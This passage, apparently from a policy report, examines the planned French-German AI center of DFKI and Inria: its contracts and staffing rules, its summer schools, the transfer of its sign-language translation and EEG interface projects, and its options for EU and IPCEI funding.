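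Disputes usually go first to the two coordinators, then to the heads of both institutes within a set number of weeks, and then to a mediator. If mediation fails, a court or arbitrator has to decide. The contract should name the applicable law and the court, because the EU fallback rule for contracts that don't is hard to apply when both sides do the same kind of work. Companies often use arbitration by private judges, but French law generally bars public bodies from it, with exceptions for some research contracts with foreign partners. Inria's lawyers would have to check whether an exception applies before signing.

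An exit clause is more important than most other clauses in the agreement, because if one institute leaves, the doctoral students still need supervisors and salaries until they finish. The clause should require the departing institute to keep paying for the posts it agreed to fund.

### Employing people on both sides of the border

The center will at first have no employees of its own unless the founders create a new entity. Its researchers will work for DFKI, Inria or a university, and some may work for two of them.

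Under the EU's Regulation 883/2004, a person with such a double appointment pays into only one country's social insurance system. Someone who lives in Saarbrücken and splits the week evenly between DFKI and Inria on two ordinary contracts is insured in Germany for both jobs, so Inria would have to pay German contributions. Civil servants, however, stay in the system of the country whose administration employs them. If a permanent Inria researcher takes a part-time contract at DFKI, DFKI would therefore have to pay French contributions on the second salary. It is often easier for one institute to employ the person and the other to reimburse part of the cost.

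Neither DFKI nor Inria awards doctorates, so a student supervised by both institutes must enroll at a university. For a degree from both countries, two universities must sign an agreement (a *cotutelle*) on supervision, time at each site, the language of the thesis and a single defense, which brings the number of organizations involved to four. A model agreement, negotiated once with Saarland University and one French partner, would be one of the more useful things the center's office could produce in its first year.

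Pay is harder to harmonize. The statutory minimum for a French doctoral contract has been €2,300 gross a month since January 2026, while a full post for a graduate on the German states' pay scale starts at roughly €4,800. German universities often give doctoral students only half or two thirds of a post, which narrows the gap, and taxes and contributions also differ. Still, one student could earn twice as much as another on the same project. Inria can't simply match German salaries, because public pay rules bind it. The center could reduce the difference with housing and travel allowances if the funder accepts them.

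### From Saarbrücken to Nancy for nine months

Suppose a researcher at DFKI in Saarbrücken earns €4,800 gross a month and goes to work with an Inria team in Nancy, the site that took part in ENGAGE. (DFKI doesn't have to follow the states' pay scale, but the figure is a reasonable guide.) She keeps her German contract and her apartment in Saarbrücken.

When DFKI sends an employee to work at Inria in France, it first has to tell her in writing how long the stay will last, in which currency it will pay her, what allowances she will get and the arrangements for her return. German law requires this for any stay abroad of more than four weeks. DFKI and Inria then agree on who directs her work and who pays. If Inria treats her as one of its own staff, the arrangement may count as lending labor, which both countries regulate. France forbids lending staff for profit, so Inria should reimburse no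 more than DFKI's actual costs.

For social insurance, DFKI applies for an A1 certificate, the EU document that proves which country's system covers a worker. She can stay in the German system if the planned posting lasts no more than 24 months and she isn't replacing another posted worker. DFKI's contributions at 2026 rates come to a little over 21 percent of her salary:

- 9.3 percent for the pension
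- about 8.75 percent for health insurance
- 1.3 percent for unemployment insurance
- 1.8 percent for long-term care

That is about €1,015 a month. She therefore costs DFKI about €5,800 a month, or €52,000 for the nine months, excluding accident insurance, bonuses, rent and train tickets. French employer contributions on an ordinary contract are often 40 percent or more. If DFKI got the posting wrong and had to pay contributions in France, it could owe nearly twice as much and would also have to register there.

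Which country can tax her salary depends partly on how her stay is divided between calendar years. Under the French-German tax convention of 1959, France can tax wages for work done in France. Germany keeps the right if she remains resident there, spends no more than 183 days of the calendar year in France, and is paid by an employer outside France. If she goes from January to September 2027, she could spend up to 273 days in France in one year and would owe French tax. If she goes for the same number of months from September 2027 to May 2028, she would spend at most 122 days there in 2027 and 152 in 2028, so her salary can remain taxable in Germany. The special rule for cross-border commuters doesn't cover her because Nancy is too far from the border.

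If Inria reimburses DFKI for a visiting researcher's salary and directs her work, the tax office may regard Inria as her real employer, in which case the 183-day exception no longer applies. The administrators who divide the costs should therefore talk to those who plan her stay.

All this assumes that the researcher is an EU citizen, but DFKI's 1,250 employees in 2021 came from more than 65 countries, according to the German science news service idw. A researcher from India or Brazil with a German residence permit for research can normally work in another EU country for up to 180 days in any 360, though sometimes a notification is required. A nine-month stay in France would require a further procedure. Some French laboratories are also in restricted zones, where every long-term visitor needs a security clearance that can take two months. The center could help by starting these checks as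 soon as it selects a candidate.

### IDESSAI and the promised careers

DFKI and Inria have organized the summer school IDESSAI since 2021, five years before they announced joint summer schools as part of the center. It is the only part of the center's talent program that predates the announcement.

The first Inria-DFKI European Summer School on AI (IDESSAI) took place online and reached about 100 students, with six keynotes, twelve courses on trustworthy AI and AI for medicine, and almost 40 speakers, as idw reported. For the second, in Saarbrücken, the organizers again invited about 100 doctoral students, according to DFKI's *IDESSAI 2022* (2022). The third took place in Sophia Antipolis, France, with the Franco-German University as sponsor, according to *IDESSAI 2023 Third Inria-DFKI European Summer School on AI* (2023) from CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories. In 2024 the school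 returned to Saarbrücken, and a few places were still free shortly before the 23 August deadline, according to idw (2024).

In 2025, participants in the IDESSAI summer school could choose between responsible AI and "twin AI", which covers simulation, robotics and digital copies of real objects. DFKI's *Join IDESSAI 2025* (2025) explains that the organizers capped each track at 50 people and added an optional course on founding a company. Fees covered lunches but not accommodation. A notice from Munich's machine learning center, MCML's *Fifth Inria-DFKI European Summer School on AI (IDESSAI 2025)* (2025), gave the dates as 21 to 25 July, but DFKI later announced the school for 6 to 10 October. According to Saarland Informatics Campus' *News Archive*, the sixth edition, in 2026, was a week on trusted AI with limited participation, but the archive does not give the limit.

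If every edition of the school up to 2025 filled about 100 places, about 500 people have attended, though the published numbers are mostly capacities or invitations. That total would be respectable for two institutes without a joint budget. But a week of courses is mainly a way to meet people, so the number of participants who later spent time at the other institute would be more informative. DFKI's announcements of the school don't include it.

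AI Grid held a smaller school in Paris in July 2026 that had a better follow-up. It had 28 young researchers, 18 from Germany and 10 from France, according to AI Grid's *Franco-German Summer School brings young AI researchers together in Paris*. They spent part of the week developing joint projects. Selected French-German teams are to continue with support from the partner organizations and present their results in Berlin in 2027, according to AI Grid's *AI for Science* (2026). IDESSAI could do the same at little cost by giving its best mixed teams a few months of travel money.

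The only information on the "bilateral career paths" is the phrase itself, in DFKI's release. With a real path, a doctoral student would know which post comes next, in which country, for how long, and who decides. Inria fills its permanent research posts through national competitions, so the center can't promise anyone a place. DFKI depends on project grants and can hardly guarantee a job beyond the next grant. The most the two institutes could credibly offer is probably a postdoctoral post of three or four years, with time at both sites and a fixed date for deciding what follows.

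### Do such programs keep researchers in Europe?

The founders hope that the center will attract top talent from around the world. There is little evidence that exchange programs keep AI researchers in Europe, and the best related study gives reasons for caution. *Studying Abroad and the Effect on International Labour Market Mobility* (Matthias Parey and Fabian Waldinger, 2011) examined German graduates during the growth of Erasmus, the EU's student exchange program. Students who go abroad may already be more adventurous, so simply comparing them with those who stay would be misleading. The study instead used differences in when Erasmus places became available across university departments. It found that studying abroad raised the probability of later working abroad by about 15 percentage points.

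A German student who has lived in Nancy is more likely to take a job in France, as the center's founders want, but she may also be more willing to move to California. The study covers students of all subjects, long before AI companies paid today's salaries, so the size of the effect may be quite different for AI researchers.

The center could produce better evidence itself by recording where its fellows work two and five years after they leave, and doing the same for applicants who narrowly missed a place. If the fellows stay in Europe more often than the runners-up, the program probably made a difference. This only works when there are more good applicants than places, and with twenty fellows a year, it would take several years to collect enough data for a useful comparison. The tracking would still cost little compared with the fellowships.

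### Signs of a center that exists only on paper

An outsider can check most of the decisions above without seeing the contract. Signs of these decisions that are harder for the founders to produce are more reliable.

- **Posts.** A job advertisement for the center, with a salary and a starting date, shows that somebody has set money aside. If no advertisement appears by the middle of 2027, the center probably consists of people who already had other jobs.
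- **A director.** New research units usually name one early. The AI center connAIx has a founding director whom the University of Stuttgart also made a full professor, according to idw's *Philipp Rothemund wird Gründungsdirektor des neuen KI-Forschungszentrums connAIx* (2026). DFKI itself announced Friedemann Kammler as head of its new Osnabrück department from 1 July 2026, the very month in which work on the French-German center was due to begin.
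- **A budget.** It can be a line in each institute's accounts and need not be large. A center that has to ask both managements for every train ticket has no budget in any useful sense.
- **A party to sign with.** A company that asks how to join should get a draft contract with a named signatory. A reply that refers it to "the partners" suggests that the founders haven't settled the legal form.
- **New work.** A seventh IDESSAI under the center's logo would show continuity, since the school existed before. A doctoral program or an exchange that neither institute offered in 2025 would count for more.

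The lack of a director at the end of 2026 would mean little, because hiring one from outside can easily take six months. A contract-based center may also do good research without ever having its own bank account. But if the center has no director, no staff positions and no money a year after the signing, a partner would do better to approach a DFKI department or an Inria team directly, since those can sign a contract and start work.

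## Taking joint research from project to product

DFKI describes the Project Factory as an "agile innovation engine" for turning French-German research projects into prototypes and software, but its announcement includes no procedure for this. Whatever procedure the founders choose, someone will have to find a problem and people who have it, assemble a team from both countries, and settle who owns the data and the results. The team will then have to build and test a prototype, and either license the result or found a company.

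Two current projects show how far DFKI and Inria now take their joint research toward a product. Most facts in the table come from DFKI's project pages, *Robust and Generalizable Sign Language Translation* (RoGSiLT) and *NEARBY*. RoGSiLT's planned result comes from DFKI's press release on the project. None of the three sources gives the size of a grant.

| | RoGSiLT | NEARBY |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Translation between text and German or French Sign Language | Brain-computer interfaces that work outside the laboratory |
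| Duration | April 2026 to March 2029 | December 2023 to February 2027 |
| Funder | German research ministry | German research ministry |
| DFKI teams | Berlin and Saarbrücken | Bremen and Saarbrücken |
| Inria team | Multispeech, with the University of Lorraine | Bordeaux |
| Planned result | A two-way prototype with a signing avatar | A database, algorithms and two demonstrations |

### Finding a user and forming a team

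The Factory can start from a company's problem or from a researcher's idea. French and German industry leaders chose the first route in their joint report of April 2026, in which the needs of industry "directly shape roadmaps" (IMT, 2026). A company that brought the problem will probably test the result and may well pay for it. But companies mostly ask for what they need in the next year or two, and few would have asked for a brain-controlled exoskeleton. Researchers can look further ahead, but they have to find the users themselves, and many do so too late. OFFIS, a computing institute in Oldenburg, sees this as a systematic problem and reports that people often consider an innovation finished before it has passed a test with real users in real surroundings (*Jahresbericht 2025*, 2026).

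Germany has a clear need for sign language translation, with about 850 interpreters for some 80,000 people, according to figures from the interpreters' association cited in *Evaluation of a Sign Language Avatar on Comprehensibility, User Experience & Acceptability* (Wasserroth, Kojic and colleagues, 2025). Deaf people would watch a translation avatar, but a railway, a broadcaster or a public authority would pay for it. A buyer who mainly wants to meet an accessibility rule may accept an avatar that deaf viewers can't follow, so deaf signers should help to choose the application and have a say in whether the prototype is good enough.

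The simplest way to divide the work is by component. According to DFKI, Inria contributes expertise in machine learning and spoken language to RoGSiLT, and DFKI contributes expertise in modeling the elements of sign languages. Dividing the work this way lets each team start at once, but the parts may not fit together at the end. Working on the same code and data from the start avoids that problem, but someone must be responsible for integration. An engineer is usually a better choice for this than a doctoral student, who needs publications and leaves after the thesis.

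Hiring takes time too. An engineer joined NEARBY's Bordeaux team about a year into the 39-month project, judging by the order of entries on the news page of Lotte, the Inria researcher who leads that work. A Project Factory with a few permanent engineers could lend one to each new project from the first month, which is perhaps the most useful thing it could do that a single grant can't.

### Agreeing on data and ownership

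Partners usually begin by listing what each brings into the project, such as existing software and recordings, and who may use it afterwards. Each institute normally owns the new results its staff produce, and both own results when they can't separate their contributions.

Joint ownership seems fair but slows licensing. Under French law, for example, an exclusive license on a jointly owned patent needs the consent of every owner or a court's permission. The Factory could avoid much of this delay by naming one institute as the licensor for each project, so that a company would negotiate only one contract. The other institute would keep a free right to use the results in research and receive a fixed share of any income.

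Data are harder to share than patents. DFKI and Inria bring more than 300 hours of news video to RoGSiLT, as well as sign language recordings from earlier projects. EU copyright law lets research organizations copy and analyze material for scientific purposes if they have lawful access to it. Companies have a weaker right, which broadcasters can withhold. A company that wanted to retrain the system for a product might therefore need the broadcasters' permission. Privacy is also a problem because the signers are recognizable, and researchers can't blur their faces without removing part of the language.

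Third-party software can also restrict a product. In *SONAR-SLT*, Hamidullah, Yazdani and colleagues (2025) expanded the training texts for their translation system with NLLB, a translation model that Meta released for non-commercial use only. A company would probably have to repeat that step with a different model. *MMS Player* (2025) describes open-source software that animates signing avatars. The software comes with an avatar only because the company Charamel allowed the avatar's distribution.

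NEARBY's partners want to publish their recordings of brain activity as an open database, after processing and anonymizing them on a secure DFKI system. Publication lets outsiders check the results and build on them, but neither institute can then sell exclusive access. The consent forms have to cover publication and commercial use from the start, since finding several hundred participants again years later would be impractical.

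### RoGSiLT: translating sign language

Sign languages have their own grammar, and signers express meaning with their hands, face, mouth and posture at the same time. Older translation systems relied on glosses, written labels that experts assign to each sign. Glossing is slow, and the labels differ between languages and regions. RoGSiLT's teams want to use fewer glosses by turning to large language models and self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled recordings.

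DFKI's work just before the project shows one way of doing this. SONAR, which researchers at Meta and Inria published in 2023, converts a sentence in any of 200 languages into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A German sentence and its French translation should get similar vectors. Hamidullah and colleagues took videos of signed sentences, extracted the appearance of each frame and the movement between frames, and trained a network to combine these into a vector *z* close to the vector *s* of the written translation. The network's error during this step is

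α‖z − s‖² + β(1 − cos(z, s)),

where the first term measures the distance between the two vectors and the second the difference in their direction, and α and β set the weight of each. A decoder then writes out the meaning in whichever language the user wants. The method needs no glosses, and videos of different sign languages can train the same network.

The researchers tested the system on German weather forecasts, using about 7,100 videos for training and 642 for testing. It scored 22.0 on BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely the word sequences match a human translation. An earlier DFKI system had scored 24.1. On BLEURT, which estimates similarity of meaning, it improved from 0.481 to 0.545. On everyday sentences in Chinese Sign Language, it scored 16.2 BLEU, slightly better than the systems the researchers compared it with.

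The system's mistakes are more informative than its scores. It turned "Sunday, the nineteenth of December" into "Sunday, the seventeenth of August", and high ground in southern Germany into "coasts". Hamidullah and colleagues class the wrong date as nearly correct because the rest of the sentence survives, but it would mislead anyone who needed the date. They also note that the language model often fills gaps with fluent guesses. Users who can't see the original can't notice these, so a product would need to mark uncertain output.

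The system can write French, but the researchers did not train or test it on French Sign Language. For *Leveraging Text-side Augmentation For Sign Language Translation*, Fabre, Lascar and colleagues (2026) used a public French Sign Language collection alongside the German weather forecasts. They also describe the scarcity of annotated recordings as a major difficulty, so RoGSiLT's planned collections of paired videos and texts could be valuable even if its translation method fails.

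For the other direction, from text to signs, Wasserroth and colleagues tested an earlier DFKI avatar with nine expert users of German Sign Language. The participants wore augmented-reality glasses and watched train announcements, then repeated what they had understood. On average they understood less than half of the sentence parts. The avatar didn't move its lips, and without lip movements the signs for "Hanover" and "blue" are identical. Some participants saw "3" instead of "13". One version let them resize and move the avatar, but this did not help them understand more.

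The sample was small, and some participants missed the beginning of a sentence because they were still looking at the menu. But all the announcements were pre-recorded animations, so the translation software can't have caused any of the errors. Such errors matter because understanding only half of a platform-change announcement is of little use to passengers. Better translation alone would not have been enough, so RoGSiLT's plan to improve the avatar's facial expressions and body movements addresses a real weakness. A good final test would use sentences the developers have never seen and compare the avatar with a video of a human interpreter.

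RoGSiLT is eight months old, and its prototype is not due for more than two years. In July 2026 the company Signapse announced that it was preparing to bring AI-generated sign language to Germany and had hired a language partner for its German model. If the Factory offers nothing until the prototype is finished in 2029, other companies may already have won its potential customers. It could instead offer parts of the system earlier, such as the facial animation or the data.

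### NEARBY: brain signals outside the laboratory

NEARBY uses electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up weak electrical signals from the brain. These signals are noisy, differ between people, and change with a person's mental and physical state, so users have to calibrate most systems at length, usually with gel under the electrodes. DFKI eventually wants an interface with dry electrodes that works all day without recalibration.

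The project's method is to record many people over long periods while varying the conditions in a controlled way, and to train algorithms that filter out noise and tolerate this variation. The teams then plan to run the algorithms in software and on programmable chips, and to demonstrate them in work with a robot and in controlling an exoskeleton, a motorized frame that moves a patient's arm.

DFKI's exoskeleton work shows why turning research into a product is difficult. *Enhancing Robustness of Asynchronous EEG-Based Movement Prediction using Classifier Ensembles* (Kueper, Kartik and Kirchner, 2026) analyzed EEG recordings from 14 healthy people, who each reached for a button 120 times, whenever they chose. A program had to detect from the EEG when a movement was about to begin. The best single model was right 89 percent of the time on selected one-second stretches of signal. In simulated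 live use, where it had to find the right moment by itself, it succeeded in only half of the attempts.

The gap is less strange than it looks. In live use the program makes a decision every 0.05 seconds, or about 65 decisions during the rest period before each movement, and a single false alarm spoils the attempt. If the errors were independent, a program that was wrong only once in a hundred decisions would still spoil nearly half of all attempts, since 1 − 0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 0.48. (Real errors are not independent, because neighboring stretches of signal overlap.)

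Kueper and colleagues reduced the false alarms by combining two different models. They multiplied the models' probabilities and accepted a movement only if the product was above 0.25 twice in a row. This raised the success rate from 50 to 65 percent, but an exoskeleton that responds wrongly to one attempt in three is not ready for therapy. The team plans to test the method next with stroke patients, whose brain signals may well be harder to read.

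At Inria, Kojima and Lotte (2026), in *Quantifying Event-Related (De)Synchronization Variability for Brain-Computer Interface*, studied the variation itself. Their measure has the form

v = (1/n) Σ d(xᵢ, M),

the average distance *d* between *n* single brain responses *xᵢ* and the typical response *M*. They calculate it separately for the timing, location and frequency of the signal. Using existing recordings of 133 people who imagined moving their left or right hand, they found that users with more variable signals tended to have less success with the interface. Most correlations lay between −0.2 and −0.4, so variability explains only a modest part of the differences between users.

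The researchers then trained programs on 20 people and tested them on another person, repeating this 100 times. The results depended significantly on how much the new user's signals varied, but not on how much the signals of the 20 did. A company may therefore get more for its money by helping customers produce steadier signals than by looking for unusually steady people to train the program on. The study shows only a correlation, though, so someone would have to test directly whether helping customers in this way works.

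Each of these papers comes from one side of the partnership, and neither uses the joint database. Data collection was still under way in January 2026, according to ANT Neuro's announcement of a talk by one of the project's leaders, *Investigating Variability in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). So the part of NEARBY that most needed both institutes has the fewest published results. The database may still appear before the project ends in February.

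An exoskeleton for stroke patients is years away from being a medical product because it needs clinical trials and approval as a medical device. DFKI has worked on reading brain signals for robotics since at least 2010. In June 2023, half a year before NEARBY began, it planned to show interfaces "for use outside the lab" at VivaTech, according to DFKI's *Franco-German AI Partnership* (2023). A trade fair demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a technology is ready.

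### Open source, an exclusive license or a new company

Open-source release is the quickest way to get research into use, and it requires no buyer. In NEARBY, Kueper and colleagues built one of their models with scikit-learn, a free machine learning library that Inria researchers first released in 2010. The DFKI team could use the French software without negotiating a contract. But somebody still has to pay for maintaining open-source software. For scikit-learn, Inria spun off a company called Probabl, which sells services around the library and employs several of its developers.

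An exclusive license suits products that need a large investment before the first sale. No company will pay for clinical trials of an exoskeleton if a competitor can immediately copy the result. But the license holder may lose interest and still block everyone else from using the technology. The institutes can limit this risk by licensing only one field, such as stroke therapy, and by taking the rights back if the company misses agreed milestones. Non-exclusive licenses would probably suit RoGSiLT's avatar better, since broadcasters and railways can use the same software without hurting each other's business.

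Teams have to make this choice early because, in Europe, researchers who publish an invention before filing a patent application normally can no longer patent it. Hamidullah and colleagues have released their code and models, Kojima and Lotte have released their software for measuring variability, and Kueper and colleagues have released their recordings. This is good scientific practice, and it means a future licensee would mostly pay for newer work, support or know-how.

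Founding a company makes sense when no existing firm wants the technology and somebody on the team is willing to leave research. Investors will ask whether the company owns or can license everything it needs, and long negotiations with the institute can deter them. For this reason, Ascenion (2025), a German transfer office for the life sciences, has helped to write standard terms. It gave intensive support to 37 start-up projects in 2024, and seven became companies that year. Others followed later, so the eventual share is higher, but a Factory with four projects should not promise a start-up every year.

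### What the two institutes have transferred so far

More than 100 companies have come out of DFKI since 1988, with over 2,500 jobs between them, according to DFKI's *Spin-offs*. More than half are still independent, and established companies have bought many of the others.

For comparison, the Fraunhofer Society, with more than thirty times DFKI's staff, had 21 spin-offs in 2024, according to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Vorstellung des Fraunhofer-Jahresberichts 2024* (2025). Relative to its present size, DFKI produces about four times as many. DFKI clearly knows how to create spin-offs, although software companies are cheaper to found than companies that make machines, and the two organizations may count spin-offs differently.

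DFKI's income from industry is harder to establish. Public grants made up about three quarters of its output in 2025, so contracts with companies accounted for at most about a quarter. Fraunhofer earned €867 million from industry in 2024, about a quarter of its budget. Neither figure measures the number of contracts or repeat customers.

DFKI's work on signing avatars shows how long transfer can take. From 2020 to 2023 it took part in AVASAG, a project on travel information led by Charamel, with sign language experts from the company yomma among the partners, according to Ergosign's *AVASAG sign language avatar*. The announcements in the 2025 user test came from that project. By then, DFKI was presenting alangu, a company for signing avatars, among its spin-offs at VivaTech. So five years after AVASAG began there was a company in the field, while deaf users still understood less than half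 of what DFKI's research avatar signed. (Alangu's own avatar may be better.)

Gretchen AI, another DFKI spin-off, sells software that helps fact-checkers, media companies and public institutions detect deepfakes and verify images. It won a "Most Promising Start-up" award at VivaTech 2025, according to DFKI (2025).

Inria's record in technology transfer is easier to follow through individual companies. People from Inria founded ILOG in 1987 to sell planning and optimization software. It grew into an international business, and IBM bought it in 2009. ILOG was a success by most measures of transfer, though the sale gave an American company control of the technology.

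DFKI now also belongs to Southwest X, a regional "startup factory" with a budget of more than €20 million for its first five years. According to idw, the consortium wants to create about 1,500 technology start-ups in ten years. If half of them were founded in the first five years, the budget would provide about €27,000 for each. The target must therefore include many companies that would exist anyway, and the Project Factory would be better off without such targets.

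### What companies are promised

Companies from both countries are to get "direct access" to the center's projects in manufacturing, health and mobility. The existing joint projects are examples of what this could involve. In manufacturing, DFKI and Inria have worked on CLIMACTIC, a system that adjusts production of custom-made goods when something changes along the supply chain. In health, MePheSTO uses speech, video and body signals from clinical conversations to look for measurable signs of psychiatric disorders. In mobility, MOVEON is meant to let a device find its position in a crowded street from camera images.

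"Access" would mean something different in each case. A manufacturer may have to hand over its own production data and will want to keep them from competitors. Recordings of psychiatric patients are among the most sensitive data, so a company might be allowed to test its software on them without receiving a copy. A carmaker interested in a positioning system might want only the code and a few days with the people who wrote it.

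The founders have not said which of these they will offer, what a company will pay, whether it can influence the choice of projects, whether it gets the first option on a license, or who may publish what and when. A small company needs to know whether it can join without a lawyer and a large contribution. If companies pay less than the market price for research or results, the center will have to check EU limits on state aid. For some products, somebody must also take on the duties of a provider under the AI Act. Until the center publishes its terms, a company should ask for a draft contract before sharing any data.

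### How transfer fails

Many prototypes fail because nobody wants to buy them. An early sign is that a project appears at one trade fair after another but no organization is named as a user. Brain-computer interfaces were part of the joint program at VivaTech in 2023, 2025 and 2026, which is reasonable for basic research but would be a bad sign for a product. Letters of support from companies are weak evidence of demand because they cost the companies nothing. The evidence is stronger if a company pays for a second trial after seeing the results of the first.

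Teams usually discover unclear ownership late, when an investor or a customer's lawyer asks for a list of rights. The Factory's managers can look for it earlier by asking each team, in the first months, for a one-page list of every dataset and outside program in the prototype, with its license. The team needs this information to license the product. The time from a company's first inquiry to a signed contract is another good measure, and the center could easily publish it.

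The most common failure is lack of maintenance. A year or two after the grant ends, the software no longer runs on current computers. Outsiders can anticipate this from the date of the last release, the number of unanswered error reports and the absence of a named maintainer. The number of prototypes built is a nearly useless indicator, since a team can build one for a fair and switch it off afterwards. The number still in use two years after the funding ended would be a better one.

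NEARBY will soon be a test of this, because its grant stops paying for maintenance of the database and software after 28 February 2027. If the Project Factory is working by then, a named person should be responsible for maintaining both.

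## Bidding for large public programs

NEARBY's teams will need new funding after February 2027, and RoGSiLT's two years later. DFKI and Inria could seek it from the EU's research program Horizon Europe, the planned IPCEI on AI, or joint French-German calls. The EU's call for AI gigafactories, very large data centers for training AI, involves much more money but is aimed at industry. Until the center has its own legal form, the two institutes would have to apply in their own names.

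| Program | Who can apply | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe | Consortia from at least three countries | European Commission, using outside experts' scores | Last calls in 2027 |
| IPCEI on AI, direct participants | Companies, usually with projects of €50 million or more | Each country, then the Commission | German deadline passed in January |
| IPCEI on AI, associated partners in Germany | Consortia led by a company, which institutes can join | German economics ministry | Next cut-off on 30 April 2027 |
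| AI gigafactories | Industry consortia | The Commission and the EU's supercomputing body EuroHPC | Closed on 12 November |
| French-German AI research calls | Partners from both countries | Both countries' funders | Last call in 2022 |

### Horizon Europe needs a third country

Horizon Europe runs from 2021 to 2027 and started with a budget of €95.5 billion. An ordinary research consortium needs at least three independent organizations from three different countries, all in the EU or associated with the program. DFKI and Inria therefore can't apply with only French and German partners. They need at least one partner from another eligible country, such as a Dutch hospital or an Italian university, with real work to do in the project.

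Outside experts give each proposal up to five points for scientific excellence, five for impact and five for the quality of the work plan. A proposal normally needs at least three points on each criterion and ten in total. The Commission then funds proposals in order of rank until the budget is spent. Applicants should hear the result within five months of the deadline and sign the grant agreement within eight.

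In the program's first years, about one proposal in six won a grant, compared with one in eight under its predecessor, Horizon 2020. In the joint French-German calls with known figures, between one in five and one in four proposals won, but each call drew only a few dozen proposals and the grants were smaller.

At a success rate of one in six, a center that submits four independent bids a year has about an even chance of winning at least one (1 − (5/6)⁴ ≈ 0.52). If each bid takes the partners 100 working days, it costs roughly €34,000 at DFKI's average staff cost, or about €200,000 per win once the five failed bids are included. EU grants don't cover proposal writing, so a shared office that writes bids for both institutes would be a sensible use of any budget the center gets.

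In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a €175 billion successor to Horizon Europe for 2028 to 2034, closely tied to a new fund for European competitiveness. The sum may change, because the member states must agree unanimously on the EU's long-term budget and the European Parliament must consent. A consortium that misses the 2027 calls could also face a gap before the successor's first calls open. Horizon Europe officially began in January 2021, but its first regular calls did not open until June.

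### The IPCEI on AI

In an IPCEI, each country pays its own participants, and the Commission checks whether the combined subsidies are acceptable. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, Heise Online, 2026) reported that 19 countries want to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI this way. Early that year, Bayern Innovativ's *BMWi launches AI initiative for industry* had described a program of over €1 billion. More countries joined in between, but that hardly explains a tenfold increase, and the larger sum may include private investment. In the earlier IPCEI on cloud computing, seven countries including France and Germany promised up to €1.2 billion and expected companies to add €1.4 billion, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.2 billion of State aid*.

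The European Commission's *IPCEI Candidates in the Design Support Hub* divides the life of an IPCEI into identification, design, assessment and implementation. In July 2026 the AI project was still in the design phase, according to the Austrian funding agency FFG (2026). The countries were writing the joint document they will submit to the Commission, while each selected its own projects on its own timetable. Germany collected proposals until 21 January 2026. The Dutch economics ministry (Ministerie van Economische Zaken) first asked companies about their interest on 24 February, and stressed in its *Uitvraag van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2026) that it was not inviting applications for subsidies. Finland's call ran from June to August, according to Business Finland's *IPCEI AI (Artificial Intelligence) funding call* (2026).

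The hydrogen IPCEIs indicate how long the remaining steps may take. In May 2021 the German government chose 62 large hydrogen projects to enter the European process. The Commission approved the first group of projects in July 2022, but did not approve the group for pipelines and other infrastructure until February 2024. The German companies in that group received their grant notices in July 2024. European matchmaking for the AI project began in March 2026. If the Commission takes as long as it did for hydrogen, it will approve the project between May 2027 and the end of 2028. The earlier date is the better guess because software needs no pipeline permits, but 19 countries have to finish their part first.

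Germany offers two ways to take part. BMWE's *Bekanntmachung zur geplanten Förderung von innovativen Projekten* (2025), the German economics ministry's call for expressions of interest, reserves the role of direct participant for companies. Their projects should cost at least €50 million and go beyond the state of the art worldwide. The subsidy can be as large as the project's funding gap,

G = −Σ Fₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ,

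where Fₜ is the money the project brings in minus what it costs in year *t*, and *r* is the return the company needs, given the risk. For example, a company that invests €60 million now and expects €12 million a year for five years, at a rate of 10 percent, has a gap of about €14.5 million. If the project earns more than forecast, the company may have to pay some of the subsidy back.

Under BMWE's *Bekanntmachung der Richtlinie zur Förderung von innovativen Vorhaben* (2026), research institutes can only be associated partners. Projects should last no more than 36 months, and a company should lead the consortium. The technology should be at readiness level 5 to 8, roughly from a version that works in a realistic setting to a finished system. DFKI's exoskeleton control is probably not mature enough, but RoGSiLT's avatar might qualify once its prototype is finished.

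The German ministry can approve grants to associated partners without waiting for the Commission's decision on the whole IPCEI, because these grants fall under a general EU exemption. This makes associated partnership the more useful route for a center that wants results within a few years.

### Gigafactories are for industry

The Commission opened its gigafactory call on 30 July 2026. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reported for the Associated Press that it wants up to seven sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, about four times the power of the data centers now running in the EU. The plan is for €10 billion of public money to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Loupia (2026), in *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*, put Brussels' share at €5 billion, with 18 member states backing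 the project, so the states presumably provide the other €5 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, wrote that only about €1 billion had been committed so far.

A single AI gigafactory needs at least €4 to 5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). DFKI would need more than forty years to produce output worth that much. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) names Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a supermarket group, among the German contenders. Haeck's *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (2026) lists Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain, but not France, as the countries behind the largest plans.

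The call closed on 12 November, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, which also noted that a gigafactory may spread across several countries. The center can no longer join a bid, but it can still become a customer. Open Future describes the public contribution as guaranteed demand, meaning that public bodies promise to buy computing time, which will need users. The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). The center's researchers could now ask the winning consortia and their governments how much time they will set aside for research.

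### A bid from first contact to grant

A consortium for the German part of the IPCEI needs a company that wants the result enough to lead and to pay its share. Lists of past participants are a good place to find one. The Paris exoskeleton maker Wandercraft took part in a French-German workshop on AI in manufacturing in 2025 and would be an obvious company for NEARBY to contact. The ministry counts the participation of startups and small companies in a bid's favor. Adding a partner in the last week to fill a gap usually makes a bid worse.

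The ministry wants a work plan with milestones that assigns each work package to a partner, and a plan for how each partner will use the results. Each package should have one leader, because if DFKI and Inria lead it together, reviewers and later the partners themselves will ask who makes the decisions. Bidders must also show how their project relates to the value chain that the participating countries have agreed on. RVO, the Dutch enterprise agency, published it as *Value Chain Description* (2025).

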